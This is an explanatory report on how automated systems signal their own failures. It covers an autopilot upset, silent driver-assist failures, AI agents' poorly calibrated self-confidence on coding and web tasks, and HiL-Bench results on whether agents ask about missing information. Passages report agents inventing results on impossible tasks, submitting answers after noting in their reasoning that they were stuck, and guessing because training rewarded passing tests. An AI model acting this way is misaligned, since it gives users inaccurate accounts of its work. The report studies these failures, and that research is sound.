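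A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but in cruise the autopilot controlled roll only through the surfaces on the wings. It held the wings nearly level by applying more and more left control as the aircraft slowed. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. When the autopilot reached the limit of its control, the aircraft began to roll right. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, and the aircraft rolled over and dived. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

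The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments properly, and that overreliance on the autopilot contributed. It also found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The wings looked normal until late in the sequence because the autopilot was holding them that way. The growing problem showed in the position of the control wheel, which the autopilot turned steadily further to the left.

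A trigger that monitors only the result of automatic control will therefore fire late. Suppose a car's lane-keeping system can apply at most 3 newton metres of torque to the steering, and a leaking tyre requires an extra 0.5 each minute. The car stays in the centre of its lane for six minutes and then drifts out of it. An alert based on lane position would give the driver a second or two of warning, while an alert at 1.5 newton metres would come three minutes before the system ran out of torque. Unlike visibility, torque is easy to measure, because the system itself issues the steering commands.

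### Can drivers catch a silent failure?

At Level 2, the driver has to catch any failure the car doesn't detect, and drivers miss some too. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and gave each of them six failures on a city route. Each time, the car failed to recognise a hazard or planned a path that conflicted with it, and no alert sounded. Three hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Half the participants drove by day and half at night.

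The drivers did not take over in 32 trials, which the paper gives as 14.5%. Its counts add up to 218 trials, although 48 drivers with six failures each would produce 288. If the other 70 trials took place, the share without a takeover could be between 11% and 35%.

Some of the takeovers may not have prevented a crash. The simulator registered a takeover as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. A driver with half the average lead time would probably have hit the hazard unless they could steer around it.

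In the statistical model of Wang and colleagues, the odds of a driver taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, with a wide plausible range of about 6 to 40 times. A driver with a 97% chance of taking over by day would have about a 68% chance at night. The odds were about nine times higher when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden, and visible hazards gave drivers roughly one more second.

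The experiment mainly tested whether a display could help. Three quarters of the drivers had augmented-reality graphics on the forward view. Some saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, some saw a green line for its planned path, and others saw both. During a failure, the graphics omitted the box around the hazard or drew the path straight through it. Unlike with a takeover request, the car does not check anything against a limit, so the driver has to notice that a pedestrian on the road has no box.

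The boxes improved drivers' reported awareness of the situation compared with no display, and drivers with greater awareness took over more often. But the display type had no statistically reliable direct effect on takeovers. The two displays that showed the planned path also raised trust in the system, by about 16 and 21 points where the average score was 46. This is a concern because the system had just failed, and a driver who trusts it more may watch the road less. The paper's discussion attributes greater awareness at night to heightened vigilance, but its results show that awareness was slightly lower at night.

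Drivers may catch a failure sooner if they are already steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people overtake slower traffic on a country road in virtual reality. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and participants controlled only the steering. In each of eight automated drives, the system followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. In four drives, the driver and the automation steered together throughout, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the driver applied enough force to take over.

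Drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured. With shared steering, timing stopped when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, while in the other mode it stopped when the driver gained control. The margin doesn't depend on that definition, so it is better evidence that shared steering helped, but the effect was only about a third of a standard deviation. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation.

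Neither experiment includes a group that received an alert for the same failures, so neither can show how many misses an alert would have prevented. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier studies that made other comparisons. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared silent failures with manual driving and found that drivers braked later and took over less well in the silent failures. Louw and colleagues found that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly to a silent lane-keeping failure and strayed further from their lane. Both results suggest that drivers respond worse when they have to detect a failure themselves, but they don't separate the effect of a missing alert from the effect of automation on attention.

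The participants also had good reason to be watchful. Those in the first experiment practised on a silent failure before they began, and George and colleagues told theirs that the system might cause collisions. Each automated drive in the George study lasted about 100 seconds and included a failure, whereas a commuter may go months without one.

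## How well can an AI agent predict its own failure?

A driver who watches the road can sometimes catch a failure that the car hasn't detected. A person who gives an agent a coding task and returns an hour later sees only a patch and a closing message, and has to decide whether to check the work. If the agent could estimate its chance of success, the person could check the doubtful patches first. The harness could also have the agent escalate whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Both uses require the agent to give lower estimates on tasks it fails than on tasks it completes, and agents often don't do this.

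### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. An agent that states 80% on each of 50 tasks should complete about 40 of them. Researchers usually measure the error by sorting tasks into ten groups by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and computing the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all tasks) × |success rate in group − average confidence in group|.

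An agent that always states 75% and succeeds 35% of the time has an ECE of 0.40.

Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen successful task than about a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 1.0 every success ranks above every failure.

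The Brier score reflects both properties. It compares each confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

A lower Brier score is better. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when the agent states the true chance. An agent that states 50% every time scores exactly 0.25.

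Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Take two invented agents that each complete 35 of 100 tasks:

| | Confidence on successes | Confidence on failures | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 35% | 35% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Agent B | 99% | 98% | 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless as a trigger because they are the same for every task. Agent B is extremely overconfident, but a harness that escalated every task with an estimate below 98.5% would catch all 65 failures with no false alarms. A trigger therefore depends on discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate failures from successes. Calibration still matters when a person relies on an estimate of 98% being accurate.

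### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version in 2022, testing whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. According to the overview in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), methods that ask for stated confidence are the only ones that need no access to the model's internals, no repeated runs and no training data.

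Software can also read the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) it generated. A low average suggests uncertainty, but a model can be uncertain about wording and still get the facts right. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

Another method runs the same task several times and measures how often the answers agree. This comes closer to a measured limit, because the software counts disagreements instead of relying on the model's assessment of itself. But eight runs take eight times as much compute, and all eight answers can be based on the same misreading of the task. Agreement is also harder to judge for code than for short answers, since two different patches can both be correct.

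Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past runs with known outcomes, using features of each whole run, such as its length or how the token probabilities changed during it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested several of these methods on agents that answered hard questions by searching the web. For two models on three benchmarks, they compared the confidence the agent stated at its last step with ten measures of agreement between eight runs. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the six combinations, and both exceptions were on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated runs thus gave little benefit for these web-search agents, and most researchers who study agents simply ask the agent to state its confidence as a number.

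### A hundred coding tasks and three models

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a patch counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

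A separate agent, built on the same model as the working agent, estimated the working agent's chances of success. It could read files but not run code. Before the work, it saw the task and the repository. During the work, it saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, and in one variant its instructions were to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The results therefore show what a model can infer from reading, and an agent that had run the code itself might know more.

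| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
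| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models were far too confident. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. The Brier scores for the estimates made before and after the work ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 50% to every task.

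The AUROC values are close to chance, and 100 tasks are too few to estimate them precisely. For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so they could be useless or moderately useful. The only reported interval clearly above 0.5 is for Claude's estimates after looking for bugs, with a lower bound of 0.51.

For all three models, the estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the agent had a patch to inspect afterwards. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent that estimated beforehand gave 45% because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, which it couldn't look up. The agent that estimated afterwards saw a tidy patch and gave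 82%, but the patch failed.

A harness that interrupts an agent when its confidence falls during the work would do no better. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, well below its actual success rate, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. But estimates fell on successes and failures alike, and the averages for the two outcomes stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates even fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve. Its confidence declined in 97% of runs, so the harness would have interrupted nearly all of them. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. A live harness would have the further difficulty of not being able to detect when an agent is halfway through.

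### What looking for bugs changed

The instruction to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate, which improved calibration. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so its failures were no easier to pick out. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The gaps for Claude and Gemini suggest that they found some real faults, but either gap could be chance in a sample this small.

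One patch that failed, for example, added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the library catalogue OpenLibrary fetches. An ordinary reviewer approved of the small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, saw that another function would leave the field out of the response anyway, and gave it 25%.

A second opinion from a different model is of limited help. When the estimates made before the work are reduced to "will succeed" or "will fail", all three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. The models mostly erred in the same direction, by overestimating their chances of success, much as glare can affect both a camera and the detector that inspects its images.

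### Calibration without a usable trigger

Overconfidence is easy to correct once enough outcomes are known. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's estimates after the work. This method passes every score s through a curve with two fitted numbers, a and b:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)).

The correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But as long as a is positive, it doesn't change how the tasks rank by confidence, so the AUROC remains 0.58. The corrected estimates are well calibrated, but most are close to a one in three chance that the patch will work.

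To see what an AUROC of 0.58 means for a trigger, assume that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. (Real estimates fit this only roughly; Gemini's bunch up near 100%.) With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the curves lie this far apart:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.58) ≈ 0.286 standard deviations.

Suppose the harness may escalate 20% of the tasks that would have succeeded. That puts the threshold 0.842 standard deviations below the average success, which is 0.842 − 0.286 = 0.556 below the average failure. The share of failures below the threshold is

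coverage = Φ(−0.556) ≈ 29%.

Out of 100 tasks, the agent succeeds at 35 and fails at 65. It escalates 7 of the successes and about 19 of the failures, and misses the other 46 failures. Escalating 26 tasks at random would have caught about 17 failures, two fewer than the agent's self-assessment. A person who accepts the remaining 74 patches without checking gets a working one 38% of the time, compared with 35% if the agent escalated nothing.

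The same calculation for other values shows how good the signal has to be:

| AUROC | Failures caught | Failures that pass (of 65) | Unescalated tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 52 | 35% |
| 0.58 | 29% | 46 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 46% | 35 | 44% |
| 0.85 | 73% | 17 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 4 | 86% |

The right threshold depends on how bad misses and false alarms are, but at an AUROC of 0.58 no threshold works well. To catch 90% of the failures, the agent would have to escalate 88 of the 100 tasks.

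### Better estimates at the end of the run

Agents that report their own confidence as they work have done considerably better than this. Li and colleagues had five open-weight models answer questions from three research benchmarks and give a confidence score with every tool call. At the last step, the scores had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

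They attribute the late improvement to changes in search direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and stated 70% confidence, then searched for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate and stated 60%. It stated its lowest confidence, 55%, with the query that combined the clues and led to the answer. The earlier scores applied to searches that it later dropped. On BrowseComp, an English web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had more than eight.

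Suppose the harness escalates whenever confidence is below 90%. At the end of the run, this catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the escalations are warranted. At the average failure rate of 62%, that means about 54 escalations per 100 tasks, six or seven of them needless. Halfway through the run, the same threshold catches 96% of the failures but escalates about 93 tasks out of 100.

Calibration was still poor at the end, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34, so these agents are a milder version of agent B. The threshold works only because someone found out that a 90% estimate from these agents means something closer to "possibly".

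Waiting until the end is fine for a research answer or an unmerged patch, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database or sent an email. Signals came somewhat earlier in command-line work, where such things happen. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, three of the models reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the earlier signals to the lasting effects of each command, which make it harder to change direction, and they did observe fewer changes of direction.

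These figures are higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found after coding work. The two studies used different models and tasks, and their estimates also drew on different evidence. A TerminalBench agent has just run commands and read the error messages, while the reviewers in the other study could only look at a patch. Differences in difficulty may also contribute, because an agent can get a high AUROC just by being less confident on the hard tasks, which is easier when a benchmark mixes trivial tasks with nearly impossible ones. Running both procedures on the same tasks would show how much each explanation matters, but nobody has done this yet.

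An agent with access to its own run may still estimate its chances poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models, after every tool call, to estimate their chance of success on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. All ten were overconfident. Only four had final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first call. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

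In that experiment, the Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's fell under the separate reviewer. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting point. A harness using their estimates would have predicted failure less well late in the run than at the start.

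None of these experiments includes a model released since mid-2026, so current models may do better. But there is little evidence that more capable models are generally better at predicting their own failures. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting 1,140 short Python tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The GPT and Llama models showed no such pattern.

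### Asking the agent for more self-assessment

People can't tell from a single confidence score why an agent is unsure. The agent may be unable to find the right product, or the customer may not have said what colour they want, and the agent needs to ask a question only in the second case. Matsnev therefore had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. If uncertainty about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent had to ask for clarification.

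He tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had lost a detail such as a colour or the place to put an object. On average, the agents recognised the incomplete tasks better than agents that reported only one number, but results varied widely between models and settings. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete household tasks, and 94% of the tasks in which it asked were incomplete. In the shopping tasks, those figures were 11% and 27%. An agent that asked at random would have reached about 50% on the second figure, because half the tasks were incomplete. GLM-4.7, using the same instructions, reached 83% and 69%. The test itself may explain some of the low scores, because a shopper who asks for "a shirt" might be happy with any colour.

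The confidence scores were no better calibrated than elsewhere. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks and three sets of instructions, and the model was always overconfident.

The extra instructions may also have made the agents worse at their work. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, agents that only stated their confidence completed 28.6% of tasks, those that also kept their earlier statements in view completed 27.8%, and those that reported both numbers completed 27.0%. For GPT-5.1 on REAL, which simulates 11 real websites, success fell from 32.1% with the simplest instructions to 19.2% with the fullest. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, it fell from 31.9% to 26.1%. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution", meaning that the agent uses some of its reasoning to judge whether the request is complete and has less left for the task.

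That is plausible, but his results support it only weakly. Each agent attempted about 100 tasks per benchmark, so a six-point difference could easily be chance, and the overall averages moved by less than a point at a time. On WebShop, GPT-5.1 did best with the middle set of instructions, at 41.8%, and the household benchmark shows the same pattern. The fall on REAL is large enough to take seriously. Anyone who instructs an agent to report its confidence should at least check that it still completes as many tasks.

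### Training a predictor on past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a separate predictor, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, without changing the agent's instructions. The predictor computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run. These features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, what happens at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, then combines the features into a probability of success.

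The results on three sets of questions, using the version that selects the most useful features, were:

| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trained predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

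The predictor nearly eliminates calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam but hardly improves discrimination, as with Platt scaling. Under the bell-curve model, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.644 catches about 37% of failures when the harness escalates 20% of successes. On SimpleQA, it would catch about 55%, which is an improvement but still far from reliable.

The predictor needs past runs labelled as successes or failures. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, and at those sizes the simple model beat neural networks that read the raw probabilities. A company whose agent does the same kind of work every day could collect a few hundred labelled runs. But the labels have to be right, and for work without tests, a person or another model has to judge each run. The method also needs the token probabilities, which rules it out for many commercial models.

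The training runs must also resemble the new work. A predictor trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained on HotpotQA. But on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA. A predictor trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, although its AUROC of 0.645 matched that of the predictor trained on the exam. It could still rank the runs, but its probabilities were far off, so a threshold set on the old work would have triggered at the wrong rate.

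Training on seven datasets together reduced this problem. The resulting predictor had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks not among the seven. This was slightly better than the ECE of a predictor trained on GAIA itself. Its AUROC was 0.647, so it would still miss most failures.

### Training the agent to predict the outcome

Developers can also train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each household task six times and estimate at every step its chance of eventually succeeding. Training rewarded estimates for being close to the eventual outcome, as measured by the Brier score, so the agent gained most by stating its true chance. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

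In a related experiment on recorded runs, training raised the agent's AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. However, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failed runs tend to last longer, so any score that falls over time appears to predict failure. After removing the effect of length, Hathidara still found an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training, so the agent had learned something beyond the length of the run.

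Matsnev found the same problem. On the household benchmark ALFWorld, the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's confidence over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing every confidence score with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and the number of steps alone gave 0.96 to 0.99. A step counter still isn't a good trigger, because the final length is known only when the run is over, and at step 10 every run still in progress has the same count.

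The trained agent had mainly learned to recognise hard tasks. From its first step, it was less confident on tasks it would fail. It still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and showed only some early signs of this ability in one environment. Recognising hard tasks is useful for triggering escalation because the agent can hand them over before it has done any damage. But it doesn't help when the agent makes an unlucky mistake on an ordinary task, where a person is least likely to check.

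### From an estimate to a request

An accurate estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models small contracts for Python tasks. A model could accept or decline each contract, and if it accepted, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. They selected the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting or declining all of them earned nothing on average.

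The models' choices largely matched their own estimates, and they accepted bad contracts because they expected to succeed. After seeing the results of several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make money. Its AUROC had not improved, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures but kept accepting nearly as many contracts.

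During longer work, an agent's actions follow its judgement less closely. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the tasks, but it also stopped on its own, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

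They then had software rewrite the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules, and keep the versions that scored best. This raised the share of fully correct responses from 45% to 94% on the tasks used for selection. The results of a similar search on a customer-service benchmark did not carry over to new tasks, where the agent still responded correctly to 8 of 32 impossible requests and completed 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19.

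## Do AI agents ask when they lack information?

Some tasks are impossible no matter whom the agent asks, such as recovering eleven records when only five ever existed. Many others are feasible but lack a fact that someone could supply in a sentence, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. When researchers put gaps like this in coding and database tasks, even the best agents asked about fewer than two thirds of them. How often an agent asked depended on both its model and its harness.

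### How an agent asks

Most harnesses give the agent a tool for asking the user questions. The harness lists this tool, with a short description, alongside those for reading files and running commands. When the model calls it, the harness pauses the run, shows the question to the user and returns the reply to the model as the tool's output. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) identifies the built-in versions as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code, requestUserInput in Codex and ask_question in Antigravity. Another harness, OpenCode, has no built-in version.

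The user sees a question only if the model generates the call. Developers can influence whether it does through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's task. They can instruct the agent to ask about anything unclear, search for the answer first, or work without interruptions.

Training also shapes how readily a model asks. Developers train coding agents largely on tasks with automatic tests and reward patches that pass. Suppose an agent that guesses a missing value is right 20% of the time. It earns the reward on those tasks, but it earns nothing by stopping to ask if the training environment has nobody to answer. Over thousands of tasks, the agent learns to guess. Some developers train against this habit. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy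 in practice* (2026).

A permission prompt may look like a question from the agent, but it has a different trigger. Claude Code requests permission before it runs shell commands, edits files or reads files outside its starting folder, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. This is a measured limit because the prompt depends on the type of action, not on the agent's confidence. It rarely helps with a missing fact, since the user sees an edit to approve and may not realise that the agent guessed a number in it. Users can also switch these prompts off. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. In those sessions, the user depends on the agent to ask when it lacks information.

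### HiL-Bench: 300 tasks with missing facts

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published HiL-Bench in April 2026. They took 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn plain-language questions into database queries. Experts introduced three to five information gaps into each task, for a total of 1,131.

In 42% of the gaps, a fact is missing, such as how many seconds count as quick in a question about "quick pit stops." Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which different people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

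The experts rejected gaps that an agent could reasonably fill by itself. A missing number of retries doesn't qualify, for example, because an experienced developer would guess three. The answer to a gap also can't appear anywhere in the files or reveal the answer to another gap.

A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the gaps in the task. If the question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one, and a very broad question gets none. When Trinh and colleagues checked these decisions against human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

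The agents attempt the tasks under three conditions:

- The agent has no question tool. This confirms that it can rarely pass by guessing.
- The agent receives all the answers at the start. This shows whether it has the skill to do the work.
- The agent has the question tool and must decide whether to use it. The system prompt tells it that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its surroundings.

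An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct, a measure called pass@3.

### Scoring the questions

The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. The score, called Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall (coverage) and precision (the share of questions that target a gap):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The agent in the earlier example, which asked 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps, scores 14.5%. An ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 44%, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for poor precision by asking more questions. An agent that uncovered the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%. One that asked a single good question would score 33%, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

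### How far the pass rates fall

These are the pass rates for the four models with published results both with full information and with optional questions:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Coding, full information | Coding, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
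| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The fall is enormous, but part of it follows from the design, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has a 61% chance of asking about each gap in a database task, whatever it does about the others, and the task has four gaps:

chance of asking about all four = 0.61⁴ ≈ 14%

chance of doing so in at least one of three attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 36%.

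That is close to the 39% it achieved. The pass rate therefore makes a trigger that fires on most gaps look nearly useless. Coverage describes the trigger more directly:

| Model | Database, coverage | Database, precision | Coding, coverage | Coding, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
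| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 43% | 35% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 65% | 14% | 55% |

Most models covered fewer gaps in coding than in database work. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with a common pattern without recognising it as a gap. In database work, the missing information can be something like a company's definition of an overcrowded school, which has no common pattern to copy.

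Asking more questions didn't necessarily uncover many more gaps in the information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per coding task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.8, but each model uncovered roughly one of the three or four gaps. Only about a quarter of Claude's questions were relevant.

GPT-5.5 asked about twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4, and the pass rate on coding tasks rose from 1% to 32%. Based on the two older models, Trinh and colleagues describe the failure to notice gaps as a stable trait of the GPT family, but GPT-5.5 seems to have changed it considerably. The published scores end with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models may be even better at asking.

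### Agents that notice and carry on

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. In most of their failures, the GPT models acted on a wrong belief and never reached a point where they might have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks, but its questions were often too broad.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the research, reports this in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. That figure represents nine of only 20 database failures, and the agent had no tool for asking questions in those runs. With the tool, it happened in eight of 20. The second figure is more informative because the agent could have asked in those eight runs and didn't.

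### How realistic the test is

In HiL-Bench, a wrong guess always ruins the result, because the experts removed every gap with an obvious default. Ordinary instructions contain many gaps that an agent can fill safely, and an agent that asked about all of them would be exhausting to work with. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of conversation logs find incomplete instructions are common. This supports studying incomplete instructions, but it doesn't show how many of their gaps are as harmful to guess wrong as those in HiL-Bench.

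Every HiL-Bench task also has at least three gaps, so an agent that always asks something is never wrong to ask. The precision score counts wasted questions on these incomplete tasks, but it can't measure how often the agent would ask unnecessarily about a complete one. If most tasks were complete, most false alarms would occur on them.

The simulated human is easier to ask than a real colleague because it answers immediately, always knows the answer and never gets annoyed. A real colleague may be asleep, and an agent that has to wait until morning has a stronger reason to guess. But the simulated human is less helpful when a question is vague. It replies "irrelevant question" and gives no hint, while a real colleague would probably ask what the agent meant, or mention a second problem while answering the first. This difference probably lowers the measured coverage of agents that start with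 broad questions.

An agent can ask for the missing information and still fail, because it also has to use the answers. Laban and colleagues found that models do worse at a task when they receive its instructions piece by piece. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each passed about 20% of the tasks, with Ask-F1 scores of 43% and 30% respectively, so GLM apparently made better use of fewer answers.

### Training a model to ask

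If models guess because their training rewarded guessing, different rewards should change the habit. Trinh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks.

The model gained 0.3 points for every question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for every irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the share of gaps that it had asked about. In a task with four gaps, a question that uncovers a new one therefore earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. If p is the chance that a question does so, and every other question counts as irrelevant, asking pays when

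0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.1 / 0.65 ≈ 15%.

This reward trains the model to ask even if only one question in six or seven will be useful. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty. At 0.5 points per wasted question, asking would raise the expected reward only if the question had more than a 48% chance of being useful.

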